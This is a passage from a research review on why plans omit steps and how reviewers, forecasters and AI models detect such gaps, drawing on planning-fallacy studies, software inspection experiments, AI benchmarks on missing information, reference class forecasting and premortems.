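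Gettys, Pliske and colleagues (1987) found much the same with possible actions in *An Evaluation of Human Act Generation Performance*. When asked for ways to relieve a university's parking shortage, individuals missed many options, including good ones that others thought of, and overestimated how complete their lists were. Actions are closer to a plan than faults are, because somebody has to carry them out. But these actions were alternatives, so the university could build a garage or run a bus and solve its problem either way. A missing step in a plan, such as laying a building's foundations, may have no substitute.

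Both studies compared each person's list with a larger set of possibilities that the researchers assembled. These sets may be incomplete, and some of their items may be too trivial to matter. Missing items would make people's lists look more complete than they were, so people would be even more overconfident than they appeared. Trivial items would have the opposite effect, but they can't explain all the omissions in the parking study, because people there also missed good options.

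When a reviewer stops searching because nothing else comes to mind, that is therefore weak evidence that the list is complete.

### Estimates from an incomplete specification

None of these people had to carry out a project. Planners who have to carry one out usually start from a specification, a description of the work, which can have gaps too. Lorko, Servátka and Zhang (2019), in *How to Improve the Accuracy of Project Schedules?*, give the example of a customer who orders software and describes only its main features. The developer will also have to write the smaller functions that connect those features and make the program convenient to use.

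The researchers tested the effect in a laboratory. People read a description of a task, estimated how long they would need, rated their confidence in that estimate and then did the task. They earned money for both the accuracy of their estimate and their performance, which gave them reason to think about the estimate and not to dawdle.

One group received only a basic description of the task. Another received the same description with one more relevant detail. Others received the basic description and the average time earlier participants had taken, either before making any estimate or after making a first one. Each addition was a single piece of information, so the researchers could compare the value of a more detailed description with the value of knowing how long the task had taken others.

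| What people had, compared with the basic description alone | Tendency to estimate too little time | Typical size of error | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more detail about the task | Smaller; right on average | No clear improvement | Same |
| Average time taken in the past | Smaller | Smaller | Same |

People who lacked the detail underestimated how long the work would take, but they were just as confident as those who had it. Lorko and colleagues connect this with Kahneman's rule "what you see is all there is", meaning that people judge from the information in front of them and don't lower their confidence for what is missing. This is the closest result so far to the case of a plan with a gap, because people were estimating a duration and the missing information was about the work itself.

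People given the fuller description were no more confident, and they had no good reason to be. The extra detail removed the average bias but made individual estimates vary more, so their typical error was no smaller. The comparison with the past record is stronger evidence that confidence does not track accuracy, because there the estimates became more accurate and confidence still did not change. In either case, an outsider who asks planners how sure they are will learn little about whether the specification is complete.

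The past average helped whether people saw it before or after their first estimate. Like any outside view, it can correct a date without showing which steps the plan is missing.

The participants were planners in a small way, since they were estimating their own work. An outsider would have even less chance to notice the missing detail through working on the task. But an experienced customer or engineer might know what such specifications usually leave out, which a newcomer to a laboratory task could not.

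### From missing causes to missing steps

A project can fail because nobody does a step it needs, so a plan that omits such a step also omits a possible cause of failure. In that sense, the fault-tree results apply directly to plans. If a plan for a clinic leaves out the operating licence, a reviewer who judges the plan's chances from the listed steps will overlook one way the clinic could fail to open, and will probably think the plan is safer than it is.

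The size of the effect may carry over less well. Suppose a budget's listed items cost 100 and unlisted items will make up 44.1% of the final total. The final bill is then 100/0.559, or 179. A reviewer who allowed for unlisted items as the mechanics did for unlisted causes would set aside 21.5% of the total and expect a bill of 127. That reserve of 27 covers only about a third of the missing 79. It is unknown whether real reviewers would do this. Many budgets also have no line for unlisted items, so the reviewer would first have to think of adding one.

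Plans also differ from fault trees in that their steps depend on each other. The causes in a fault tree can be listed in any order, and removing one leaves no visible gap. But if one step of a plan ends with a design and the next begins with a finished machine, a careful reader may notice that the plan omits building the machine. Such a gap could be easier to find than a missing branch of a fault tree. An omitted step that no listed step visibly depends on, such as getting permission or training the staff, might be just as hard to find as a missing branch.

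Sometimes a plan overlooks how its parts affect one another, rather than a separate step. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, engineers had designed the five emergency cooling systems to work independently, but the electrical cables for the safety systems ran too close together, and a single fire damaged all five. A reviewer could have approved each cooling system separately and still missed the danger, because it came from how the parts were arranged. Similarly, the designers of the DC-10 airliner had not realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital controls. Slovic and colleagues use these cases to show how experts overlook ways that systems can fail. But such cases are memorable because they went wrong, so they don't show how often engineers find similar gaps in time.

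Judging a fault tree also differs from looking for missing steps in a plan. People who saw a fault tree gave each category a share of the failures, and nobody asked them to name what was missing. A mechanic might have felt that the tree lacked something without knowing how many failures to assign to it. Someone asked to find the missing step might search harder, but asking people about completeness had limited benefit, which suggests that the request alone is not enough.

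The experiments also test only half of the original claim. They show that people neglect omissions, but not that omissions are harder to notice than errors, because they include no false or impossible causes for people to criticise. To compare the two, researchers would need to plant errors in a document and remove items from it.

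## How often do reviewers find a step that is known to be missing?

Reviewers tend to miss most of the faults that researchers plant in a document. In one study, physicians found omissions about as often as errors, but AI models usually find omissions much less often than errors. These results come from tests with seeded omissions, which are items that researchers remove on purpose to measure how often reviewers notice. Most of the tests used medical notes, software requirements or short how-to guides, not plans for large projects.

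### Physicians and planted faults

Biro and colleagues (2025) planted omissions and errors in AI-drafted messages to patients. The reviewing physicians caught about a quarter to a third of each, according to Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*.

This counts against the claim that noticing an omitted step is harder than criticising a stated one, but it is weak evidence about projects. A message to a patient is short, and a physician has a good idea of what it should contain. An outsider judging a new kind of factory may not know what the plan should include.

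The result also depends on which faults the researchers chose. Planting glaring errors and subtle omissions would have made omissions look harder to find, and the reverse could hide a real difference. Equal detection rates show that these particular omissions were about as hard to find as these particular errors.

### Inspections of software requirements

A user requirements document describes what a new program must do, usually before anyone writes the code. A missing requirement is similar to a missing step in a plan, because the developers may not discover the gap until much later.

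Schneider, Martin and Tsai (1992), in *An Experimental Study of Fault Detection in User Requirements Documents*, gave nine independent teams the same document with a known number of planted faults. The teams found few of the faults, which confirmed the result of an earlier project. Some teams did better than others, and some types of fault were harder to find. The researchers were testing a method in which several teams inspect the same document separately, so that one team may catch what another misses. Martin and Tsai (1990) had proposed it in *N-Fold Inspection* for software whose failure would be especially serious.

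Reviewers in the same team can also pool what they find, but holding a meeting seems to add little. In *Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections*, Porter, Votta and Basili (1995) had 48 computer science students, in 16 teams of three, inspect two documents each, first alone and then in a team meeting. The share of faults first found at the meeting was close to the figure of about 5% that Votta had found in 50 industrial design inspections, and well below the 25% or so that Humphrey had claimed was usual. Faults that a member had found alone but never reported at the meeting offset these gains, so a team found roughly what its members had found separately.

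### How far extra reviewers add up

If each reviewer independently has a probability *p* of finding any given gap, *n* reviewers together find a share 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ of the gaps. The table uses a *p* of 30%, which is within the physicians' range. In the last column, the average is still 30%, but half of the gaps are easy to find (a 55% chance per reviewer) and half are hard (a 5% chance).

| Number of reviewers | Share found if all gaps are equally hard | Share found if half are easy and half are hard |
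|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 45% |
| 3 | 66% | 53% |
| 5 | 83% | 60% |
| 9 | 96% | 68% |

A project would need 7 reviewers to find 90% of the gaps in the first case and 32 in the second, because extra reviewers in the second case mostly find the same easy gaps again. If no reviewer could think of the hard gaps, adding more reviewers would never raise the share found above 50%.

Shared blind spots can also make a review look more thorough than it was. Suppose a plan has 100 gaps and two reviewers each find 30. If all the gaps are equally hard to find, about 9 will be on both lists. If half are easy and half are hard, the overlap could be about 15. A manager could estimate the total number of gaps by multiplying the lengths of the two lists and dividing by the overlap. With an overlap of 9, this gives the correct total of 100, but with an overlap of 15 it gives only about 60.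 A large overlap may therefore mean that the reviewers missed the same gaps, rather than that they found nearly all of them.

### Gaps in experts' own records

Experts leave things out when they describe their own work, so comparing a plan with an expert's account of similar work may not reveal every gap. Fox and colleagues compared 98 notes that clinicians had written about medical consultations with transcripts of what was said. The notes came from two public collections, and every one differed from its transcript in at least one way that mattered. The notes averaged 10.7 such differences in one collection and 7.1 in the other.

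In the first collection, 56% of all differences were facts missing from the note. Some of these omissions were reasonable, because clinicians keep notes short and the comparison was stricter than ordinary medical practice. But about a third of all differences in that collection were graded "critical".

If researchers use an expert's incomplete document as the answer key, they may also mark a reviewer wrong for finding a real gap in it. Fox and colleagues therefore built their own answer key from the transcripts.

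### When an AI model has the original

Organisations increasingly use AI models to check documents, including documents written by other AI models. Some tests give the model both the original and the incomplete version, so it can find the gap by comparing them. In other tests the model sees only the incomplete version and must find the gap based on what the task requires, as a reviewer of a new project would.

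Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *AbsenceBench*, tested whether language models can find missing lines when they have the original for comparison. They removed about 10% of the lines from poems, number sequences and sets of changes to computer code, then gave 14 models both versions and asked which lines were missing. The score, F1, combines the share of missing lines that the model listed with the share of its listed lines that were really missing, and is high only when both shares are high.

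The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with extra reasoning, averaged 71%. It scored 95% on number sequences and 87% on poems, but only 31% on code changes, where no model scored above 40%.

Three of the models also took a reversed test, in which the researchers inserted lines and asked the models to find them.

| Type of text | Score on inserted lines | Score on deleted lines |
|---|---|---|
| Poems | About 99.5% | 30% to 74% |
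| Code changes | At least 86% | 29% to 36% |

Fu and colleagues suggest that this difference comes from how the models process text. The models use a mechanism called attention to relate pieces of text to each other, but a deleted line leaves nothing in the edited version to relate to. When the researchers put a marker wherever a line was missing, scores rose by 35.7% on average. This fits their explanation, but the markers also showed where the gaps were, which would make the task easier even if the explanation were wrong.

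The models did worse when fewer lines were missing. This is discouraging for plan review, since a serious plan may lack only one or two steps. But these models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. Any model that can run a file-comparison program could find exact deletions without reading the text closely.

### Notes that leave out part of a conversation

Fox and colleagues used a harder version of the task. Their models read the transcript of a medical consultation and judged whether a note about it was good. The note was worded differently from the conversation, so the models could not check it against the transcript line by line.

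The main test had 293 notes with a fact removed and 202 with a fact added or altered. Each was paired with a correct version that was otherwise the same. The researchers tried eight ways of getting a verdict from one model and measured how often the flawed note scored lower than the correct one, counting a tie as half.

| Fault in the note | Flawed note scored lower, across eight designs |
|---|---|
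| Fact added or altered | 79% to 94% |
| Fact removed | 50% to 63% |

Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. In practice, a reviewer has only one note and no second version to compare it with, and the model did even worse under that condition. The design that was best at comparing two versions flagged 8.3% of notes with omissions and 6.5% of complete notes.

Asking the model for a yes-or-no verdict on completeness raised the first figure to between 40% and 42%, but the model then also flagged about 32% of complete notes. The request mainly made the model more likely to flag any note, whether or not it was complete.

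The model in these tests had to answer without reasoning first. A model from another family, tested on two of the designs, was still much worse at detecting omissions than other errors. But with one of those designs, it flagged 19% to 21% of notes with omissions and at most 4% of complete ones, so the size of the weakness depends on the model.

The researchers got better results by having the model first list the facts in the transcript and then check whether each was in the note, but it still missed most of the notes with omissions. When it did this in separate steps, it caught 24.6% of those notes and wrongly flagged 2.7% of complete ones. When it did everything in one answer, it caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. The one-answer version also had room to reason, and without that room the same instructions had done little better than chance at comparing twins.

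This method works because the transcript contains everything the note should cover. A reviewer of a project plan would need another source for the list of required steps.

The experiment also showed that an omission can be hard to detect when the missing fact is still mentioned elsewhere. About a third of the facts in the correct notes appeared more than once, and 44% of attempts to remove every trace of a fact failed the researchers' checks. When a second mention survived, the best of the eight designs did barely better than chance. Similarly, if a project plan includes staff training in its budget but allows no time for it in its schedule, a reviewer who has seen the cost may not notice the gap in the schedule.

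### Recognising an item and listing them all

These failures may occur partly because judging an item is easier than producing a complete list. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, gave models a short list of words and a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter". The models either judged one word at a time or listed all the words that fitted. In one family of models, F1 for judging rose from 0.60 in the smallest model to 0.77 in the largest, while F1 for listing rose from 0.26 to 0.48.

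The models could express the rule accurately, scoring about 0.99 when asked to write it as a small computer program. But when they had to produce the whole set in one attempt, they left out many words that they could have recognised individually.

Models showed the same weakness when reviewing lists of correct answers in which researchers had planted faults. They noticed wrongly included items six to seven times as often as missing ones. The models also objected to correct lists, so some of these detections may have been lucky. After subtracting false alarms, the detection rate was 30 percentage points for wrongly included items and 9 points for missing ones, and the latter was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

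Reasoning before answering reduced GPT-5.1's gap between judging and listing from 0.259 to 0.008 on a task with a simple rule. But when models had to write tests for computer programs from descriptions and examples, reasoning reduced the gap for one model and did not help GPT-5.1. Project planning is more like the second task, because no short rule states which steps a new factory or a software launch needs.

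### StepBench

Rahmani, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *STEPBENCH*, tested AI models on plans without giving them the original. They took 6,885 sets of instructions from wikiHow, a website of how-to guides, and removed steps they considered unnecessary. They made five tasks from each set, which typically has only four steps.

| Task | What the model receives | What it must do | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
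| Last-step selection | All steps but the last, and four options | Choose the last step | 78.8% |
| Missing-step recovery | The steps with a marked gap, and four options | Choose the missing step | 78.2% |
| Incorrect-step detection | All steps, with one replaced by a wrong step | Identify the wrong step | 71.1% |
| Reordering | All steps in a random order | Restore the original order | 63.0% |
| Next-step generation | The goal and the first steps | Write the next step | 79.7% |

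In the missing-step task, the three wrong options come from other wikiHow procedures. One closely resembles the missing step, one is from another procedure in the same category, and one is from a different category. The score is the percentage of procedures for which the model picks the right option, so guessing would score 25%.

The researchers also asked each model to write a complete plan from the goal alone. Another AI model judged whether the plan had a fault serious enough to make it fail. For example, one plan for turning all-purpose flour into cake flour had the cook sift the flour repeatedly but never add cornstarch, so the flour would have stayed the same.

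Two models that wrote plans of similar quality scored very differently on missing steps.

| Model | Valid full plans | Missing-step recovery | Last-step selection | Incorrect-step detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command A | 67.4% | 59.1% | 65.5% | 61.2% |
| Qwen3 14B | 66.2% | 24.9% | 53.9% | 56.9% |

The difference suggests that a model can write a reasonable plan but be unable to say what is missing from someone else's. If so, the quality of a model's own plans is a poor guide to how well it would review a project. Models that wrote better plans did tend to recover more missing steps, but plan quality was less strongly related to performance on this task than on any of the other four.

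Qwen3 14B scored no better than guessing on missing steps, even though it chose the right last step from similar options more than half the time. The wording of the task may be partly responsible, because the instructions asked for a "step index" and a weaker model might have given the position of the gap instead of the number of the correct option.

Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol did better on missing steps than on incorrect ones, while most of the other models did worse. Gemini 3 Flash recovered 78.2% of missing steps and detected 71.1% of incorrect ones. In the missing-step task, however, models are shown where the gap is and given four options that include the answer. They get neither kind of help in the incorrect-step task, so the two scores are hard to compare.

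StepBench therefore doesn't test whether a model would notice a gap it hasn't been told about. Researchers could test this by removing a step from some procedures, renumbering the remaining steps and mixing these procedures with complete ones. They would then count how many gaps the model found and how often it reported a gap in a complete procedure.

The answer key also has some errors. In a check of 200 edited procedures, a majority of the human judges approved only 81.5%. Memorisation of wikiHow pages probably doesn't explain the scores, because average missing-step recovery was only half a percentage point lower on procedures published in 2026, after the researchers adjusted for topic and length.

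### Tasks that cannot be done as stated

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing whether models notice a gap without help. In *Agent Planning Benchmark*, they asked 12 models to plan tasks using a given set of software tools, such as a search engine. They made 400 of the tasks impossible, in four ways, and counted how often each model refused. The averages below are across the 12 models.

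| Why the task was impossible | Average refusal rate | Lowest and highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements contradicted each other | 72% | 60% to 80% |
| The model could not access a needed image or video | 47% | 11% to 89% |
| A necessary tool was missing | 36% | 2% to 75% |
| Necessary information was missing | 33% | 6% to 65% |

On average, models refused contradictory tasks about twice as often as tasks with missing tools or information, which supports the claim that omissions are harder to notice. A contradiction is visible in the text, but detecting missing information requires working out what the task needs, and the models had no complete version to compare with.

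Some models did almost as well with missing tools as with contradictions. GPT-5 refused 75% of tasks with a missing tool and 80% of contradictory ones, but only 40% of those with missing information. A missing tool may be easier to detect because the model can't write the step that uses it, whereas it can fill in missing information with a guess and continue.

However, the refusal rate is an imperfect measure of how often a model detects a gap. A model might detect the gap and try to work around it, or refuse for the wrong reason. A model that refuses too many tasks would also appear to detect more gaps than it does. Comparing the four kinds of task within the same model reduces this last problem but doesn't remove it.

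*Load-Bearing Context* (2026) gave models linguistic puzzles with some of the examples deleted and told them not to answer if the remaining information was insufficient. The models almost never declined. Their accuracy fell only slightly, mainly because many of the deleted examples were redundant, so answering was often reasonable. But they also kept answering when the deleted examples were essential.

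### Faults that people had already found

Detection rates can be much higher when the answer key consists of faults that people have already noticed. In *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025) used AI models to check detailed records of other AI systems at work. Human experts had marked 281 errors in these records. A group of AI judges, each looking for a different kind of problem, found 267 of them (95%). A single general judge found at most 154 (55%).

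These records contained both what the systems had planned and what happened next, so the judges could sometimes see a bad plan fail, whereas an outsider reviewing a proposal has only the plan. The judge responsible for plan quality did less well than the group as a whole. It found 52% of the planning errors with manually written instructions and 76% with automatically improved ones.

The 95% also excludes any error the human experts overlooked. If people and AI models tend to miss the same gaps, the answer key will leave those gaps out, and missing them won't lower a model's score. When researchers remove a step on purpose, they know it is missing even if every reviewer overlooks it.

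## Which methods make over-optimism and gaps easier to see?

Buehler and colleagues removed the optimistic bias from a set of forecasts without making them more accurate. They gave 123 students a computer assignment that took about an hour and was due in one or two weeks. One group only predicted when they would finish. A second group first reported how close to the deadline they had finished similar assignments, and the researchers told them to keep this in mind. A third group reported the same thing, then worked out the date they would finish if they kept to their habit, and described a plausible way this could happen.

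| | Only predicted | Recalled past assignments | Recalled them and linked them to this one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted days | 5.5 | 5.3 | 7.0 |
| Actual days | 6.8 | 6.3 | 7.0 |
| Average optimistic bias, in days | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Average size of error, in days | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Students who finished in the predicted time | 29.3% | 38.1% | 60.0% |

Recalling the past did little by itself to reduce over-optimism, even though these students had just written that they usually finished about a day before a deadline. When students linked the past to the present assignment, the average bias disappeared, but only because forecasts that were too late now balanced those that were too early. Among students with the same deadline, predicted and actual times were no more closely related in this group than in the others.

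The students' predictions also had no detectable correlation with how close to the deadline they usually finished. Everyone became more cautious, including students who had no need to be. Buehler and colleagues suggest that students learned from the exercise, more generally, that something unforeseen would probably slow the work down, though the students' written thoughts gave no direct evidence of this.

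Any method for improving forecasts therefore has to pass two separate tests: whether it reduces optimistic bias, and whether it improves discrimination or helps people find real gaps.

### Reference class forecasting

Reference class forecasting is a procedure for taking the outside view. The forecaster collects similar past projects, measures how far each one's outcome differed from its original forecast, and uses the distribution of those errors to correct the new forecast.

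In 2004, Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI wrote a version of reference class forecasting for the UK Department for Transport. Later that year, engineering consultants applied it to a planned tram line in Edinburgh. The planners had budgeted £256 million for the work plus a 25% reserve, or £320 million in total. Based on past projects, they needed a 40% reserve (£357 million in total) for an even chance of staying within budget, and a 57% reserve (£400 million) for an 80% chance. The tramway opened in 2014, three years late, and cost the equivalent of £628 million in 2004 prices.

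The correction was in the right direction but much too small. One project can't show that the method is inaccurate. Even a perfect forecaster would expect one project in five to exceed the higher figure, and projects often change between an early business case and the opening. But the consultants had warned that their figures were probably too low, because the guidelines were meant for projects at the point of the decision to build, and this one was at an earlier stage, when estimates are less reliable.

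Wiese, Buehler and Griffin (2016), in *Backward planning*, cite tests in which reference class forecasting reduced overruns on large construction projects, but they think it is relatively rare for forecasters to have a class of comparable projects readily available. When several classes are plausible, a planner who wants an early date can argue for the class that predicts one.

*Using Our Past to Predict Our Future* (Friesdorf, 2020) tested the method on personal projects in four experiments with 1,425 people. Participants listed similar past projects and recorded how each had turned out, usually as the number of days it finished before or after they had predicted. Some also saw the average of these figures, with instructions for using it. Participants then predicted when they would finish a current project. The procedure reduced bias in three of the four experiments. Overall, it made predictions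 about three quarters of a day later and reduced bias by about half a day.

In the last experiment, Friesdorf learned when 273 American adults had finished. On average, those who did not use the procedure finished 0.44 days later than they had predicted, while those who used it finished 0.42 days earlier. The procedure replaced a small optimistic bias with a pessimistic one of about the same size. Of the people who used it, 72% finished by their predicted date, compared with 61% of those who did not, but this difference could be due to chance.

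There was no sign that the full procedure helped distinguish earlier finishers from later ones. The correlation between predicted and actual finishing times was only .09 in the group that followed it, compared with .33 to .50 in the other five groups. The groups averaged fewer than 50 people, so the low figure may be due to chance. Friesdorf suspects that people made a "blunt, uncalibrated adjustment", much like Buehler's students.

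These participants also had to build their reference class from memory. In two of the experiments, they recalled finishing past projects slightly earlier than predicted, so their reference class showed no optimism to correct. Their memories also depended on when the researchers asked. In the last experiment, participants who recalled past projects before making a prediction remembered finishing about half a day late, while those who recalled them afterwards remembered finishing slightly early. Written records would avoid this problem.

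A closely matched reference class can work better. Lorko and colleagues reduced people's errors by telling them the average time that earlier participants had taken. But everyone in that study did the same task, and the researchers had timed it. People planning a new railway or software project seldom have timings from an identical project.

### Splitting the task into parts

Unpacking a task means listing its parts before estimating the whole. Kruger and Evans drew on support theory to introduce this as a remedy for the planning fallacy in *If You Don't Want to Be Late, Enumerate* (2004). In one of their experiments, people estimated how many days they would need for their Christmas shopping. Those who first listed everyone they planned to buy for gave longer estimates. In a University of Waterloo thesis, Moher writes that the planning fallacy is minimised when people unpack a task this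 way.

Later results were mixed. Wiese and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which similar strategies failed, and another in which making a detailed plan increased optimism. They report that unpacking works less well when a task has few parts, has easy parts, or is far in the future. In *Unpacking Planning Fallacy*, Huang (2021) found no reduction in bias when online workers unpacked their to-do lists. In a conference poster, Carney (2023) reported that unpacking lengthened estimates only under "aleatory" uncertainty, the kind people attribute to chance rather than to their own lack of knowledge. The poster did not test whether the longer estimates were more accurate.

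Mentioning only the quick parts of a task can even make an estimate shorter. Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas, in *Unpacking Estimates of Task Duration*, showed 152 students the same dictionary page and asked how long it would take to format. Students gave shorter estimates when the question mentioned adding italics and boldface, which are quick to do, than when it mentioned no parts. Estimates were longer when the question mentioned inserting phonetic symbols, which is slow, than when it mentioned italics and boldface.

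In another experiment, students estimated how long they would need to get ready for a date after going jogging. Those whose instructions mentioned taking off their jogging clothes gave longer estimates than those told about putting on the clothes they had chosen. Hadjichristidis and colleagues think people imagine the steps after the one mentioned in more detail than the steps before it, so mentioning an early step draws attention to more of the work. Mentioning parts that people would have thought of anyway made no difference.

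These experiments measured estimates, not actual durations, so they can't show which wording gave the most accurate answer. But they give an outsider a reason to be careful with an itemised plan, because the planner chooses the items, and a list of quick ones might make the whole project seem shorter than no list would.

### Working backwards from the goal

Project managers often recommend backward planning, which means starting with the last step before the goal and working back to the present. Wiese and colleagues ran four experiments on it. In the first, 232 students imagined that it was 2 p.m. and they had a dinner date at 8 p.m. They filled in a timeline of half-hour intervals with everything they would do to get ready. One group planned backward, another planned forward, and a third received no instructions about direction.

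In all four experiments, people who planned backwards predicted they would finish later. The fourth experiment also recorded when people actually finished, and the backward planners' predictions were less biased. Answers to follow-up questions suggested that backward planning may draw more attention to interruptions and competing demands and lead people to think of steps they would otherwise have missed.

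Backward planning is a promising way to find gaps, because someone working back from a finished product has to ask what must be in place just before each step. But people who report new insights have not necessarily found steps that the task needs. Researchers could test whether backward planning helps people find those steps by removing a known step from a plan and comparing how often forward and backward planners add it back.

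### Imagining that the plan has failed

In a premortem, a team imagines that its project has already failed. Each member writes down reasons for the failure, and the team then pools them and looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

Part of the idea behind the premortem comes from an experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989), in which people explained events described as either certain or possible. People gave longer explanations of the certain events and mentioned more concrete happenings. Whether the event was in the past or the future mattered much less. A premortem may therefore help because people treat the failure as certain, and imagining that they are looking back from the future may add little. The experiment compared the kinds of explanation people gave, but it did not test whether they could identify the real causes of a failure.

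Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) tested the premortem on a plan for handling a flu epidemic. People who did a premortem lost more confidence in the plan than people who listed its advantages and disadvantages or only its faults. Lower confidence is an improvement only if the plan is poor. The study used one plan, so it can't show whether a premortem reduces confidence more in bad plans than in good ones.

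Wiese and colleagues cite one study in which simpler prompts to think about obstacles led people to predict later dates, and others in which the prompts had no effect. People seem less likely to explain obstacles away when they imagine the task from an outside observer's viewpoint, which suggests that a team might benefit from including someone with no stake in the project.

A premortem can leave a forecaster's numbers unchanged. Dan Mayland gives an example in *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which collects predictions from experts and from "superforecasters", people with an unusually accurate record. To predict the share of American ride-hailing trips that driverless cars would provide, he started from 0.27% in late 2024 and a trend of doubling each year. In his premortem, he imagined that his forecast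 had been wrong. It could be too low if regulators were lenient and Tesla converted many existing cars at once, or too high if an accident led to a regulatory backlash.

Mayland's final forecasts were 2.2% for 2027 and 17.3% for 2030, the same as annual doubling alone gives. One year without growth would have halved the 2030 figure to about 8.6%. The premortem gave him reasons his forecasts might be too high or too low, but no way to calculate how much weight each deserved. This is one person's description of his method, not a trial of it.

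### When a longer list of risks backfires

In *Identification of More Risks Can Lead to Increased Over-Optimism* (2010), Jørgensen found signs that listing more risks makes people less cautious. In four experiments, he randomly assigned software professionals to spend less or more effort listing risks. In the first three, developers then estimated the hours they would need to build a small system and the project's chance of success. In the fourth, project managers judged whether a conference would succeed.

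| Participants | Average number of risks listed, less effort / more effort | Median estimate in hours | Median stated chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 developers in Ukraine | 2.5 / 3.0 | 160 / 150 | 80% / 80% |
| 49 developers in Vietnam | 1.0 / 3.4 | 120 / 80 | 80% / 85% |
| 50 developers in Poland | 1.0 / 4.1 | 316 / 200 | 70% / 80% |
| 29 project managers in Norway | 2.9 / 7.9 | not asked | 55% / 70% |

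No single experiment is convincing. If the extra effort had no effect, random variation would still produce differences at least this large in the expected direction 5% to 30% of the time, depending on the experiment and the measure. The experiments are more persuasive together. Combining their results in a standard way (adding them up on the scale of a bell curve) gives a figure of about 2% for the chance of success and 6% for the hours.

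The Polish experiment also shows that developers can identify an important risk and still not allow enough time for it. Four companies had already built essentially the same system, taking a median of about 700 hours. The developers who listed more risks estimated less than a third of that. In both groups, one of the risks that developers most often considered important was connecting the new system to the organisation's existing databases, which had been a major reason the companies overran.

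Jørgensen offers several explanations. People tend to list the most serious risks first and minor ones last, and the last risk may dominate their overall impression. Among the Polish developers asked for more risks, 15 of 25 rated their first risk as highly severe, but only three gave their last risk that rating. People may also notice that risks are getting harder to think of and conclude that few remain. A long list may also make them feel in control. In all three experiments with developers, those who had put more effort into listing risks rated themselves more competent to build the system. The experiments could not show which explanation was right.

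Jørgensen chose simple systems so that developers would be unlikely to find an important new risk by thinking longer, and they made their estimates hurriedly, right after listing the risks. The results therefore don't apply to a review that uncovers a serious gap, and Jørgensen still considers thorough work on risks essential. He recommends first estimating the hours needed if nothing goes wrong, then listing the risks, adding time for each one, and adding a reserve for risks that nobody has thought of. With this procedure, a longer list can only increase the estimate. He had not yet tested it when he published the experiments.

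### Checklists

People can unpack a task or imagine its failure only with the ideas they already have. A checklist can include a step that nobody present would have remembered. For example, software estimators might list activities that teams overlooked in earlier projects, such as moving old data or training users, and go through the list before agreeing on an estimate.

Jørgensen recommends supporting each stage of an estimate with checklists and historical data. But a checklist doesn't guarantee a cautious estimate. In his Vietnamese experiment, the group told to spend more effort on risks also received a short checklist of possible risk factors, and its median estimate was a third lower than the other group's. The groups also differed in other ways, so the checklist may not have contributed to the lower estimate.

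A checklist may need to be quite specific to help people find gaps. In the inspection experiment by Porter, Votta and Basili, students who used a general checklist found no more faults in software requirements than students without a checklist. Students who each had detailed questions about one class of fault, such as missing or ambiguous information, did better.

Formal rules can also serve as a checklist of necessary steps and their minimum lengths, though most plans have no such rules to consult. Mayland, the superforecaster, had to predict whether AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous problems in mathematics, by 2027. He read the rules of the institute that awards the prizes and learned that it waits at least two years after a solution is published. A solution would therefore have had to appear by the end of 2025, and he put the chance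 at 2%.

### One small project, two methods

An invented example shows what a reference class and a premortem can each contribute. A baker plans to turn an empty shop into a café in 12 weeks: two for design, six for building work, two to install the ovens and two to train the staff. The shop's electricity supply is too weak for the ovens, and the power company needs eight weeks to upgrade it. The baker doesn't know this, so the upgrade isn't in the plan.

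An outsider has records of ten similar cafés. The ratios of actual to planned time were 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.6, 1.7, 1.9, 2.2 and 3.0, so only one café opened on schedule. The median ratio is 1.5, which raises the 12-week forecast to 18 weeks. Eight of the ten cafés took no more than 1.9 times as long as planned, so a cautious lender might allow 23 weeks.

The outsider can now doubt the 12-week forecast without knowing anything about electricity. But the calculation would give the same 18 weeks for a shop with a good electricity supply, so it doesn't reveal the missing step or distinguish this café from a safer one. The forecast also depends on which cafés are in the reference class. If the three slowest cafés were the only ones in old buildings, and this shop is in an old building too, using only those three raises the median ratio to 2.2 and the forecast to 26 weeks. That class fits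 better, but it contains only three cases.

For the premortem, the baker, the builder and two friends imagine that it is week 30 and the café is still closed. They write down five reasons:

- the builder took on another job
- the ovens arrived late
- the landlord refused permission for the ventilation
- the ovens overloaded the electricity supply
- the manager quit

The plan has no step for getting the landlord's permission or checking the supply, so the group has found two possible missing steps. The list doesn't show which of them is real or how much time to add. If the group added two weeks for each of its five reasons, the forecast would rise from 12 weeks to 22. Ten reasons would raise it to 32, so the total would depend on how many reasons the group could imagine. The exercise might also make them feel so well prepared that they left the forecast at 12 weeks.

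A few phone calls can answer the questions the premortem leaves open. The landlord has no objection to the ventilation, but the power company says the upgrade will take eight weeks. If the baker orders the upgrade on the first day, it will be ready when the building work ends in week 8 and need not delay the opening. If the baker discovers the problem only when the ovens arrive in week 8, the supply won't be ready until week 16, and the café can't open before week 20.

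The outsider should not simply add these eight weeks to the 18 from the reference class. The earlier cafés probably ran late partly because of forgotten steps, so the 18 weeks already include some time for such problems. The outsider also should not return to 12 weeks once the baker has ordered the upgrade, because the plan may have other gaps that none of the four people thought of.

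## Have outsiders been able to tell which AI forecasts were realistic?

Some outsiders put money behind AI promises that failed, but in the forecasting studies with the best records, outsiders more often expected too little of AI than too much. Three much-discussed recent forecasts, from Anthropic, OpenAI and the scenario *AI 2027*, turned out to be late, partly right or hard to check, and the people who made them supplied most of the evidence about them.

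The lender in the café example could look up ten similar cafés, but nobody has comparable records of earlier attempts to automate AI research. Outsiders have therefore had to rely on company statements, their own judgment and benchmarks (standard sets of test problems for AI models).

### Promises that failed

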